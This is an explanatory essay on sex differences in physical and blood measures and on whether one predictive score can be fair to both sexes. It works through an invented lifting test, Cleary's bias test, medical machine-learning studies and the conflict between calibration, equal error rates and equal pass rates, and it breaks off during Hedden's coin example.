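# Can one predictive model be fair to both sexes? Gender-neutral scoring when men and women differ physically

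## How a score sorts people, and how men and women can differ

A predictive score is a number that estimates something not yet observed about a person. An employer might use the weight an applicant can lift to judge whether they could do a loading job. A doctor might enter a patient's age, blood pressure and cholesterol into a risk calculator to estimate their chance of a heart attack in the next ten years. The model that turns these measurements into a score can be anything from a table of points to a program fitted to past records.

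The same model is often used for men and women, although the sexes differ on average in strength, body size, blood chemistry and the diseases they get. Statisticians, doctors and courts all face the question of whether one model can be fair to both. It is hard to answer, partly because the usual definitions of fairness conflict.

To make decisions with a score, someone has to choose a threshold, or pass mark. People who score at or above it get the job, the drug or the further test, and the rest do not. (In some blood tests, the people below the threshold need attention, but the logic is the same.) Moving the threshold changes who gets what without changing anyone's score, so a complaint about a test may be about the score, the threshold or both.

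Sex and gender are also distinct. Sex concerns the body, including chromosomes, hormones and anatomy. Gender concerns how people identify and live, and how others treat them, as men, women or neither. Sex is the better predictor of physical performance, according to Senefeld and Hunter's *Hormonal Basis of Biological Sex Differences in Human Athletic Performance* (2024). Data sets often blur the distinction. *Haemoglobin thresholds to define anaemia from age 6 months to 65 years* (Braat, Fielding and colleagues, 2024) pooled eight sources of health data, of which four had recorded sex and four gender. All eight relied on people's own answers and had only male and female as categories. The "sex" a scoring model uses is therefore a recorded category, and a person's hormones or muscle may be far from typical for it. Many writers call a test that ignores this category "gender-neutral", but "sex-neutral"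 is more exact.

### The gap in averages, and the overlap

Men and women differ widely in grip strength. *International norms for adult handgrip strength* (Tomkinson, Lang and colleagues, 2024) combined 100 studies covering 2.4 million adults in 69 countries and regions. At ages 30 to 34, the median man gripped with 49.7 kg and the median woman with 29.7 kg, about 60% as much. A woman at the 95th percentile for her sex gripped with 40.4 kg, which would put her between the 10th and 20th percentiles of men. Such gaps are usually measured in standard deviations, a unit of spread; in a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. The grip gap is roughly two and a half standard deviations. Most of the data come from richer countries and probably from healthier people than average, but a gap this wide would remain even after a large correction.

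Some of the difference in grip strength between men and women is due to size. Tall people grip harder, so Tomkinson and colleagues also report strength divided by height squared. On that scale, the median woman reaches 69% of the median man's value, and the woman at the 95th percentile of women moves up to between the 30th and 40th percentiles of men. Age can matter as much as sex. The median man in his early eighties, at 32.3 kg, is weaker than about a third of women in their early thirties.

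Men and women differ less in aerobic capacity, and their ranges overlap far more. The standard measure is peak oxygen uptake, the most oxygen a person's body takes up per minute in all-out exercise. Houtkamp, Pool-Goudzwaard and colleagues (2025), in *Reference values for cardiopulmonary exercise testing-derived parameters for cardiorespiratory fitness*, had people aged 55 to 75 from one Dutch city pedal to exhaustion, and 632 of them reached a true maximum. At 55 to 59, the median was 36.2 millilitres per kilogram of body weight per minute for men and 29.3 for women, 19% lower. A woman at the 75th percentile was about level with a man at the 25th. At 70 to 75, the women's median was 10% lower, and more than a quarter of the women did better than the median man. Each age group contained different people, all healthy enough for a maximal test, so some of the narrowing may reflect who was still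 fit to take part.

Holdsworth, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Basis of Sex Differences in Human Performance and Exercise‐Associated Pathology*, report that women's peak oxygen uptake is 10 to 15% lower than men's and attribute most of the difference to the heart and blood. From puberty, men have 15 to 20 times as much testosterone as women, which builds muscle and raises the mass of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. Men's hearts also pump more blood per beat, even relative to lean body mass. Men's advantage varies a lot with the task. Among world-record holders, it is 27% for the heaviest weightlifters and about 8% for marathon runners. Women's muscles also tire more slowly at the same relative effort.

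Haemoglobin is about 12% lower in women before menopause than in comparable men. In *Reference Intervals of Hematological Parameters Among Healthy Adults in Northern Sudan*, a small study of 141 men and 112 women, the men averaged 14.0 grams per decilitre and the women 12.4, a gap of just over one standard deviation. The middle 95% of men ranged from 11.0 to 16.1 and the middle 95% of women from 9.1 to 14.7, so most readings in either range also fall within the other.

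Men and women can differ by more than that on a blood test. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that doctors measure to judge how well the kidneys are working. Among the 46,682 healthy Beijing adults in *The effects of aging on the renal function of a healthy population*, it averaged 78.4 micromoles per litre in men and 58.5 in women, a difference of nearly two standard deviations.

Haemoglobin also has a diagnostic cutoff that already differs by sex. The World Health Organization defines anaemia as a level below 13.0 grams per decilitre in men and below 12.0 in women, so a reading of 12.5 counts as anaemia in a man but not in a woman. *Comparison of diagnostic algorithms used in guidelines on nutritional anaemias in adults* found that most guidelines used these figures, but one set the cutoff at 13.5 for men and another set it at 11.5 for women.

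The WHO figures are meant to mark off the lowest 5% of healthy people. Braat and colleagues re-estimated that point with stricter checks on health and got 13.5 for men and 12.0 for women. Thresholds like these are called norm-referenced because they depend on where a person stands among their peers. A criterion-referenced threshold depends on an outside standard, such as the level at which illness or failure at a task becomes likely. The two kinds of threshold can differ. Braat and colleagues defend separate statistical thresholds for men and women, yet they acknowledge that in some studies similarly low haemoglobin was associated with bad outcomes in both sexes.

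### An invented lifting test

Real data combine noisy measurements, unrepresentative samples and poorly recorded outcomes. An invented example with clean numbers makes it easier to see what a pass mark does on its own.

Suppose a depot needs people who can load crates for a full shift, and it scores applicants on a standard lift. Men's and women's scores both follow normal (bell-shaped) curves with a standard deviation of 10, but the mean is 60 for men and 50 for women. The gap between the means is one standard deviation, close to the haemoglobin gap in the Sudanese sample and much smaller than the gap in grip strength. A randomly chosen woman outscores a randomly chosen man about 24% of the time.

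The score is only a guide to the real job. For a person of either sex with score x, the chance of managing the crates is

Φ((x − 55)/10),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution: Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Someone who scores 45 has a 16% chance, someone who scores 55 has an even chance, and someone who scores 65 has an 84% chance. Sex does not appear in the formula. The depot sets its pass mark at 55, the point where a person becomes more likely than not to cope.

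The share of each group that passes is the part of its curve at or above 55, which is Φ(0.5) or 69.1% for men and Φ(−0.5) or 30.9% for women. The share who can do the job is the average of the formula over all the scores in the group. Because the spread of the scores (10) and the uncertainty about the job at any given score (also 10) combine to √(10² + 10²), this average is Φ((mean − 55)/√200), or 63.8% for men and 36.2% for women. The share who both pass and can do the job is the sum, over all scores from 55 up, of the share of the group at each score multiplied by the chance of success at that score.

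| Per 1,000 people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Capable of the job | 638 | 362 |
| Pass the test | 691 | 309 |
| Pass, and capable | 549 | 220 |
| Pass, but not capable | 142 | 89 |
| Fail, though capable | 89 | 142 |
| Fail, and not capable | 220 | 549 |
| Sensitivity | 86% | 61% |
| False positive rate | 39% | 14% |
| Positive predictive value | 79% | 71% |
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The first row shows the base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome. Here the outcome is being able to do the job, and the base rate is 64% for men and 36% for women. For a medical test, the base rate would be the share of patients who have the disease.

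Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome, here those who are capable, who pass. Of 638 capable men, 549 pass, or 86%. Of 362 capable women, 220 pass, or 61%. The rates differ because capable men average about 64, well above the pass mark, while capable women average about 57, close enough to it that many score just below.

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who pass anyway. Here the gap between the sexes runs the opposite way. Of the 362 men per thousand who cannot do the job, 142 (39%) pass, compared with 89 of the 638 women per thousand who cannot do it (14%). An incapable man is thus nearly three times as likely to pass as an incapable woman.

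The positive predictive value is easily confused with either of these. Among the people who passed, it is the share who have the outcome, which matters to an employer who has hired from the list. It is 79% for men (549 of 691) and 71% for women (220 of 309). The women who pass are on average slightly less likely to have the outcome than the men who pass, because they clear the same mark by less. Their average score is about 61, against 65 for the men.

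AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect ranking. AUROC doesn't depend on a single pass mark, so it can't be calculated from the counts in the table alone. It is 0.84 when capable men are compared with incapable men, and also 0.84 for women, so the test ranks people equally well within each sex. The test also makes the right call equally often, for 769 people in every thousand of either sex, but only because the depot set its pass mark exactly halfway between the two averages. That makes the women's column a mirror image of the men's, and in real data such a match would be a coincidence.

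The remaining measure is calibration within each sex, which means that men and women with the same score have the same chance of the outcome. To check it, an analyst would take everyone who scored about 60 and compare the shares of men and women who went on to cope with the crates. In the lifting test, both shares would be 69%. They would also match at every other score, because one formula governs both sexes, so the score is exactly calibrated for each.

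So a score can mean the same thing for both sexes while the pass rate, sensitivity, false positive rate and positive predictive value all differ between them. These differences arise even though the measurement is sound, because one sex's bell curve is centred ten points lower than the other's and the depot applies the same cutoff to both.

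## When the same score means the same thing for both sexes

Real employers and hospitals have records of men and women who differ in several ways at once, rather than a formula like the one in the lifting test. Only some of those differences make a shared model wrong.

X denotes a model's inputs, Y the outcome and S sex. P(X|S) is the distribution of the inputs within each sex, which in the lifting test is a bell curve centred on 60 for men and 50 for women. P(Y|S) is the base rate, 64% for men and 36% for women. P(Y|X,S) is the chance of the outcome given a person's inputs and sex. A model that ignores sex can give everyone the correct chance only if that chance is the same for men and women with the same inputs.

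One equation connects the three:

P(Y|S) = Σₓ P(Y|X = x, S) · P(X = x|S)

A group's base rate is its chance of success at each score, averaged over the scores its members have. For a continuous score, the sum becomes an integral. Women in the lifting test have a lower base rate only because fewer of them score high, and the formula gives both base rates correctly without using anyone's sex. If the women's average score fell to 40, their base rate would drop to 14% and the formula would still be exact. But if the base rates differ by more than the scores account for, men and women with the same score must have different chances of success.

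### A five-point difference

Suppose the crates are awkward for smaller people, so a woman needs 5 more points than a man for the same chance of coping. A man's chance is still Φ((x − 55)/10), but a woman's is now Φ((x − 60)/10). The lifting scores don't change, but the women's base rate falls from 36% to 24%.

The depot doesn't know this. It fits one model to the records of equal numbers of men and women, with the lifting score as the only input. At best, such a model can predict, for each score, the average success rate of the people who got it.

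| Score | True chance, men | True chance, women | Shared model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 16% | 7% | 9% |
| 50 | 31% | 16% | 22% |
| 55 | 50% | 31% | 40% |
| 60 | 69% | 50% | 62% |
| 65 | 84% | 69% | 80% |

The shared model overpredicts for women, who do worse than it estimates, and underpredicts for men. At any given score, the error is larger for the sex with fewer people at that score. Nearly three quarters of the people who score 65 are men, so the estimate there is 4 percentage points too low for men and 11 too high for women. The overall proportion of men and women in the records matters in the same way. If nine in ten were men, the model would put the chance at 48% for anyone scoring 55, which is almost right for men and 17 points too high for women.

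Overprediction can help or harm the group it affects. If the depot hires everyone whose estimated chance of coping is above one half, its pass mark will be about 57. It will turn away men who score 56 and would probably cope, and hire women who score 58 and probably wouldn't. Because of the error, more women get jobs, but they also run a higher risk of failing at them. The US Army's fitness test also overpredicted women's performance. If a disease risk calculator overpredicts one group's risk and underpredicts another's, the first group gets unnecessary tests and treatment, and the second gets missed diagnoses.

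### Cleary's test for a different relation

Psychologists who study hiring and admissions tests have a standard way to look for this error. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased for or against a group if it made consistent errors in predicting how the group's members would do. The study used SAT scores to predict the later performance of Black and white students at three American colleges. At two colleges, the prediction lines for the two groups did not differ significantly. At the third, the SAT overpredicted Black students' results. Cleary's 1968 article of the same name became the usual reference for the method, which works just as well for comparing men and women.

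The method is easiest to see with an outcome on a scale. Suppose the depot grades each worker after a month, and a grade of 55 or more counts as coping. On average a man's grade equals his lifting score and a woman's is 5 points lower, which gives the same chances as in the table. Let G be 1 for women and 0 for men. The analyst fits three equations:

- one line for everyone: Y = b₀ + b₁X
- parallel lines: Y = b₀ + b₁X + b₂G
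- a free line for each sex: Y = b₀ + b₁X + b₂G + b₃XG

Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010) set out the comparisons in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*. If free lines predict grades no better than one line, the analyst has found no sign that the sexes differ. If they predict better, the analyst compares free lines with parallel lines to see whether the slopes differ, and parallel lines with one line to see whether the intercepts differ. With enough of the depot's data, the analyst would find an intercept 5 points lower for women (b₂ = −5) and equal slopes (b₃ = 0). The single line would overpredict the average woman's grade by 2 points and underpredict the average man's by 2.

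A difference in slopes is harder to describe in one number because the prediction error changes with the score. If each extra point on the lift added a full point to a man's grade but only half a point to a woman's, a single line for both sexes could be nearly right for women in the middle of the range and badly wrong for the strongest women.

Cleary's test has a weakness that matters a lot for physical measurements. Suppose that strength affects job performance in the same way for both sexes, but the lift measures strength imperfectly because people have good and bad days. Suppose also that its reliability is 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variance in scores reflects real differences in strength. Someone whose score is far from the average for their sex has probably had a good or bad day, so the best guess at their true strength is a fifth of the way back towards that average. If men average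 60 and women average 50, the best guess for someone who scores 55 is 56 for a man and 54 for a woman. Cleary's test would then find a 2-point gap in intercepts, even though equally strong men and women do the job equally well.

Linn and Werts (1971) warned in *Errors of Inference Due to Errors of Measurement* that ignoring measurement error in such comparisons can lead to wrong conclusions. Aguinis and colleagues calculated how often this would happen, assuming a reliability of 0.8, a gap of one standard deviation between the groups' test scores and a fifth of the sample in the lower-scoring group. Analysts aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly find an intercept gap 11.7% of the time with 250 people and 45.8% of the time with 1,500.

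I would hesitate to call all of these false alarms, though.

The job is no harder for a woman than for an equally strong man, so the test misleads if the depot wants to compare people of equal strength. But a score of 55 does predict a lower grade for a woman than for a man, and the depot will overpredict women's grades until it measures strength better, for instance by averaging several lifts.

Slope comparisons tend to err in the other direction, missing differences that exist. Aguinis and colleagues re-examined a study of 17,020 white and 1,212 Black workers that had not detected a difference in slope. They calculated that the study had about a 10% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in its data.

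A test that treats men and women alike at one college or depot may not do so at another. Aguinis and Culpepper's *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing* (2024) reviews an earlier analysis of 257,336 female and 220,433 male students, in which the relation between admissions scores and first-year grades differed among colleges by more than statistical artefacts could explain. Aguinis and Culpepper note that other researchers still hold that predictive bias is small and mostly overpredicts the performance of under-represented groups.

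### Too few women in the training data

When a model does worse for women, people often first suspect that it was trained on too few of them. Rahman, Lim and Chung (2025) tested this in *Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Hand Load Estimation* by varying the share of women in the training data. Their models estimate the weight of a box from motion sensors on the person carrying it, which could help employers spot work that injures backs. Twelve men and ten women carried boxes of 4.5, 13.6 and 22.7 kg along a corridor. The researchers trained each model on five mixes, from 90% male to 90% female, and tested it on people whose data it had not used.

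When 90% of the training data came from one sex, two common methods did significantly worse on the other: nearest-neighbour models, which predict from the most similar past cases, and random forests, which combine many decision trees. With equal numbers of men and women, neither had a significant gap. The largest gap in average error was 1.49 kg, for the nearest-neighbour model trained mostly on men. But that model predicted poorly for both sexes, with an average error of 6.13 kg, about the same as always guessing the middle box.

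Training on equal numbers of men and women did not help a third method, the support vector machine, whose average error was still 0.50 kg larger for men. Rahman and colleagues then built a neural network that separates gait features related to sex from those related to load, and estimates the weight from the load features alone. It had the lowest average error, 3.42 kg, and smaller gaps between the sexes, although significant gaps remained at two of the five training mixes. Some features of gait therefore seem to relate to load in much the same way in both sexes, at least among 22 people in a laboratory.

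*Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma* (2023) reports a similar experiment, which used the health records of patients with fatty liver disease to predict liver cancer. A model trained on men had an AUROC of 0.927 for men and 0.834 for women. A model trained on women to predict further ahead scored 0.838 for women and 0.773 for men. A model trained on both sexes did better than either single-sex model, so the extra data improved predictions more than matching the patients' sex did.

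Straw and Wu (2022), in *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, rebuilt published models for detecting liver disease using the records of 441 men and 142 women in India. Among patients with the disease, the random forest missed 21 percentage points more of the women than of the men, and a logistic regression missed 24 points more. After they created synthetic female records to even out the numbers, the random forest's gap shrank to 13 points, but the logistic regression's grew to 29.

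These gaps could arise even if the blood tests mean the same thing in both sexes. In the original lifting test, the score was perfectly calibrated, but the depot still missed a larger share of the capable women and wrongly passed a larger share of the incapable men. In Straw and Wu's data, liver disease was more common among the men (73%) than among the women (65%), and this difference may explain some of the gap.

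That explanation fits less well with the results in Straw, Rees and Nachev's *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* (2024). About 32% of each sex died in their heart-failure data, yet the models missed a larger share of the women's deaths in 13 of 16 experiments. With all the inputs and the original data, they missed 36% of women's deaths and 28% of men's. Balancing the sexes with synthetic records raised these figures to 85% and 67%, which also widened the gap.

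In a second data set, on coronary artery disease, balancing cut the share of missed cases among women from 25% to 5%, while the men's share stayed near 13%. The improvement may be overstated, because the sizes of the training sets suggest that the researchers added the synthetic records of women before they set aside the test data. If so, the models were tested on cases partly built from the women they had trained on.

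More recent work on skin cancer is consistent with the heart-failure result. In *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2025) used smartphone photographs of 1,179 skin lesions from Brazil and trained two kinds of model on sets that were 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% female. The mix had no significant effect on either kind. A logistic regression on ten measured features, such as asymmetry and colour, did about equally well for both sexes. A neural network that worked directly from the photographs had an average AUROC of 0.758 for men and 0.716 for women. The researchers scored every version of the network on the same two groups of 104 patients, so the gap may partly reflect who happened to be in them.

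The five-point lifting example helps explain why balancing the data can fail. Even with equal numbers of men and women, the shared estimate at 55 was about 10 points too low for men and 9 too high for women. Adding more women to the data helps most when the model had too few to learn from, but it cannot by itself make one line fit two different relationships.

### Inputs that are harder to read in one sex

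An input can also carry less information about one sex. If the depot's bar were too thick for small hands, women's lifts would depend more on luck and less on strength. Aguinis and Culpepper show that, apart from the effect of missing variables, the slope of Cleary's line for each group equals the true slope multiplied by the reliability of the group's scores. If the true slope were 1 and reliability were 0.8 for men and 0.5 for women, an extra 10 points on the lift would predict 8 more points of grade for a man and 5 for a woman.

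A model that reads medical images can do worse for the sex that supplied most of its training data. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (Gaur, Vitale and colleagues, 2025) audited Sybil, a neural network that estimates the risk of lung cancer from a chest scan, on 5,911 scans from a large American screening trial. Sybil's AUROC was 0.88 for women and 0.81 for men, although 58% of its training data came from men. At a threshold that correctly cleared 90% of the scans without cancer, it caught 66% of the cancers in women and 53% of those in men. About 10% of scans in each sex showed cancer, so the base rate cannot explain the difference.

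Gaur and colleagues then looked for a clinical explanation. They took the ten characteristics on which the men and women differed most, including smoking and work history, and compared the sexes again among people with and without each one. The gap remained for almost all of them. For example, men were more likely to have done hazardous work without a mask, but among people who had not, Sybil's AUROC was still 0.89 for women and 0.82 for men.

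Height was the exception. Among people of similar height, the gap shrank to about 0.04 and was no longer significant. But 76% of the men and only 6% of the women were taller than 68 inches (173 cm), so the taller group had few women, and a real gap there would have been hard to detect. The researchers did not think height justified the gap, because it has no strong link to lung cancer. They suspect that Sybil relies on misleading cues, since its developers had shown that it could predict a person's sex, height and weight from a scan. A second network, which analysed only the suspicious spots in the lung, had an AUROC of 0.89 for both sexes.

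Women's breasts can leave the lungs underexposed on a chest X-ray, and some researchers thought this might explain why models did worse for women. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (*Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray*, 2023) tested the idea on two public collections, NIH and CheXpert, together covering about 95,000 patients. They trained models on sets with no women, half women or only women.

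For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the models did better for men in the NIH images whatever the training mix, and better for women in CheXpert. A bodily difference should have produced the same gap in both collections. When the researchers cropped out the lower two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts, accuracy fell slightly for both sexes and the gap remained. They also trained models on one collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only when they tested on NIH images, whichever collection the model had trained on.

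So the gap came mainly from something about the NIH collection, though the researchers could not say what. Sybil's results also seem to depend on the data, since earlier tests on other sets of scans found no difference between men and women.

### A missing variable

Men and women with the same score sometimes perform differently because the model leaves out something that affects performance. Suppose the awkward crates need a strong grip as well as a strong back. If women's grip is on average 10 kg weaker than that of men who lift the same weight, and each kilogram of grip adds half a point to the grade, women will average 5 points lower than men with the same lifting score. Cleary's test will detect this gap but not its cause. Once the depot measures grip and adds it to the model, the gap disappears. Until then, adding sex as an input would correct the average for each sex but underrate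 women with strong grips and overrate men with weak ones.

Medical data can lack variables that apply only to women. *Artificial intelligence predicts sex-specific risk of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease* (2026) compared training on each sex separately with training on everyone. Separate training made predictions more accurate for men, but predictions for women remained weak. The researchers point out that such data sets have historically left out women's reproductive history and hormonal changes, such as menopause, which affect the disease. If that is the reason, a separate model for women would lack the same information as a shared one. The researchers have not yet tested a model with those variables added, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

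### Outcomes recorded less reliably in one sex

All of these checks assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. Suppose the original lifting formula does hold for both sexes, but the foreman wrongly records one in five capable women as unable to cope. Among workers who score 55, 50% of men and 40% of women will be recorded as coping. Cleary's test will then wrongly indicate that the score overpredicts women's ability to cope. If the depot then fits a separate model for women, that model will match the records perfectly but understate every woman's chance of coping by a fifth.

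Something similar can happen when doctors diagnose one sex less reliably. Doctors detect heart attacks using troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle. Straw and colleagues cite evidence that the standard troponin criteria miss one in five heart attacks in women. Straw and Wu report that doctors are less likely to suspect alcohol misuse in women with liver disease, and that women's milder blood results can hide liver damage. A model trained on such records would learn to classify some sick women as healthy, and a test on the same records would count those errors as correct.

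Weng and colleagues found signs of a related problem in the X-ray collections. The labels came from a program that read radiologists' reports, and earlier work had shown that it could turn "no change from previous" into "no finding", even if the previous image showed disease. Some patients had more than 100 images. The researchers kept only one per patient, chosen either at random or with a preference for images labelled as diseased. The models did consistently better with the second method, which suggests that many of the "no finding" labels were wrong. The experiment did not show whether the errors were more common in one sex. To find out, someone would have to recheck a sample of men's and women's images without relying on the original reports.

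## The three fairness criteria and why they conflict

Suppose the depot fixes all of this. It measures strength well, has plenty of women in its records and employs a foreman who judges everyone alike, so the lifting test works exactly as in the original formula. People could still call the test unfair, in different senses. A woman might ask whether her score of 60 means the same as a man's 60. Women who could do the job might object that they fail the test more often than men who could. Others might point to how few women get in.

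Each of these complaints corresponds to a fairness criterion. In the formulas below, R is the score and S is sex. Y is 1 for people who have the outcome (here, those who can do the job) and 0 for everyone else. D is 1 for people who pass.

### What each criterion requires

Calibration within each sex deals with the meaning of a score. For every score r,

P(Y = 1 | R = r, S = male) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, S = female).

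In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) also require both sides of this equation to equal r when the score is an estimated probability. For example, 70% of the people with a score of 70% should have the outcome. They point out that without calibration, anyone using the scores has an incentive to treat men and women with the same score differently.

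The lifting test is calibrated exactly, but COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is not calibrated between the sexes. In records from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and Goel (*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, 2018) found that fewer than half of the women who scored 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5.

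Equal error rates deal with the complaint that capable women fail more often. This criterion needs two equations, one for people who have the outcome and one for people who don't:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, S = male) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, S = female)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, S = male) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, S = female)

Sensitivity and the false positive rate must both be the same for men and women. The lifting test meets neither condition. It fails 39% of capable women and 14% of capable men, and it passes 39% of incapable men and 14% of incapable women.

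Equal pass rates are the simplest of the three:

P(D = 1 | S = male) = P(D = 1 | S = female).

The lifting test also violates this criterion, because it passes 69% of men and 31% of women. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, thinks the criterion suits hiring and admissions, where a law may call for equal proportions, but finds it hard to justify for predicting crime. Hedden (2021) points out in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that even a perfect predictor would violate it whenever the base rates differed. At the depot, a perfect test would pass 638 of every 1,000 men and 362 of every 1,000 women, all of them able to do the job.

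Computer scientists often use the names sufficiency, separation and independence for the families to which calibration, equal error rates and equal pass rates belong.

### Where the conflict comes from

The lifting test meets one of the three criteria, and some arithmetic shows why a better-designed test could not meet all three.

Let p be a group's base rate. The share of the group who are capable and pass is p × sensitivity. For every capable person who passes, (1 − PPV)/PPV incapable people pass as well, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group who pass without being capable. Dividing that by the share who aren't capable, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate (FPR):

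FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × sensitivity

Chouldechova uses this identity to show what a test can and cannot equalise. It holds for any group and any pass mark, and both sexes in the lifting test bear it out:

- men: (0.638/0.362) × (0.206/0.794) × 0.860 = 0.39
- women: (0.362/0.638) × (0.288/0.712) × 0.608 = 0.14

Suppose the depot found a test with the same positive predictive value (79%) and sensitivity (86%) for women as this one has for men. By the identity, the women's false positive rate would be 13%, while the men's would stay at 39%. Only the first term of the identity differs between the sexes, and no change to the test can alter it, because it depends only on the proportion of each sex that can do the job.

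If two groups have different base rates and the same positive predictive value, they cannot also have both the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if nobody passes wrongly, because both groups then have a false positive rate of zero, whatever their base rates.

This result became famous through a dispute about race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. The figures in the first version of Chouldechova's paper (2016) support both claims. The false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and sensitivity was 72% and 52%. Given that 51% of the Black defendants and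 39% of the white defendants reoffended, the identity gives positive predictive values of about 62% and 59%.

That first version also wrongly claimed that calibration guarantees equal positive predictive values, and the 2017 revision withdrew the claim. The lifting test is a counterexample, since its score is perfectly calibrated but its positive predictive values differ. Chouldechova's result therefore doesn't by itself show that calibration conflicts with equal error rates.

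Kleinberg and colleagues proved a result about calibration itself. Instead of error rates at one pass mark, they compared average scores. Their theorem asks for three things:

- calibration within each group, with scores that are probabilities
- the same average score in both groups among people who have the outcome
- the same average score in both groups among people who don't

No scoring method can satisfy all three criteria unless men and women have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction. The theorem applies to human judgement as well as software.

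The reason fits in one line of algebra. Let a be the average estimated chance among a group's capable members and b the average among the rest. In a calibrated group the estimates add up to the number of capable people, so p × a + (1 − p) × b = p, which rearranges to

b = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − a).

If men and women have different values of p, the same a and b can satisfy the equation for both only if prediction is perfect, with a equal to 1 and b equal to 0. When the depot turns its lifting scores into estimated chances, capable men average 76% and capable women 57%, while incapable men average 43% and incapable women 24%. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect.

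Equal pass rates conflict with equal error rates for a similar reason. A group with base rate p has a pass rate of p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. If sensitivity and FPR are the same for both sexes, their pass rates differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (sensitivity − FPR). This difference is zero only if the base rates match or if capable and incapable people are equally likely to pass, in which case the test is useless. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves more generally that when base rates differ, removing all trace of group membership from the data, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes everything that helps predict the outcome.

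Equal pass rates can also conflict with calibration. Calibrated estimates average 64% for men and 36% for women, so the two distributions must differ, although the pass rates might still be equal at some pass mark.

Equal base rates make it possible to meet all the conditions, but they don't guarantee it. Kleinberg and colleagues' example of a score that meets them gives everyone the same number.

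### People far from the pass mark

The identity shows that error rates must differ, but not why. At the depot, a man and a woman who both lift 56 have the same chance of being able to do the job, and both pass. The gap in error rates comes from people far from the pass mark. About 31% of men but only 7% of women lift 65 or more. At least 84% of people at that level can do the job and all of them pass, which raises the men's sensitivity. A larger share of women lift far below the mark, where few people can do the job and nobody passes, which keeps the women's false positive rate low.

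Economists call this infra-marginality. A group's average includes people far from the cutoff as well as those near it, whose results could go either way, so it can be misleading. Suppose another 362 women apply, all of whom lift about 20 and have practically no chance of coping. They all fail. The women's false positive rate drops from 14% to 9%, even though the depot's decisions about the original applicants haven't changed. The rate drops because the 89 wrong passes are now divided by 1,000 incapable women instead of 638.

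Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a high false positive rate can mean that a group faces a lower threshold for being flagged or that it has a higher base rate, and an observer can't tell which from the rate alone. Nor does a high rate show that a model is less accurate for that group. In the Broward County data, their own model of violent reoffending had an AUROC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, yet the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They then deliberately made the model worse by merging low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and giving them all the group's average risk. The two false positive rates became equal only when the AUROC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

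They would rather estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and hold everyone to one acceptable level of risk. That level depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If hiring someone who can't cope harms the depot as much as turning away someone who can, and nothing else matters, it should hire people with at least an even chance of coping, which is the mark of 55. If a bad hire does three times as much harm, the required chance rises to 75%. Their approach assumes that a mistake does the same harm whoever suffers it and that each decision can be judged on its own. They accept that these assumptions sometimes fail, for instance at a school where a diverse intake benefits all the students.

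They also consider calibration a weak safeguard. The depot could drop the lift from its scoring and give every man a score of 64% and every woman 36%. Those scores would be perfectly calibrated within each sex, but with a cutoff of 50% the depot would hire every man and no women. Calibration fixes what a score means, but it doesn't ensure that the score uses the available information.

### Hedden's coins

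Philosophers have asked whether all of these criteria are requirements of fairness. If some are not, a conflict between them need not mean that fair prediction is impossible. Hedden argues that at most one of eleven criteria in the literature, calibration, is a requirement.

The argument rests on an invented case. Everyone receives a coin at random. The coins are weighted, and each has a label with its true chance of landing heads. Everyone then goes at random into room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above one half. From there the argument runs:

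1. If fairness requires a criterion, no perfectly fair predictor can break it.
2. The coin predictor is perfectly fair. It uses only the relevant fact about each person and takes no account of the room, and no other predictor could expect to do as well.
3. The coin predictor can break every criterion on the list except calibration, and can do so even when the base rates are equal.
4. So fairness requires none of the criteria that it breaks.

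To illustrate the third premise, suppose 12 people in room A each have a coin labelled 0.75 and 8 have one labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have a coin labelled 0.6 and 10 have one labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads as often as their labels predict, 10 of the 20 coins in each room land heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
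| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

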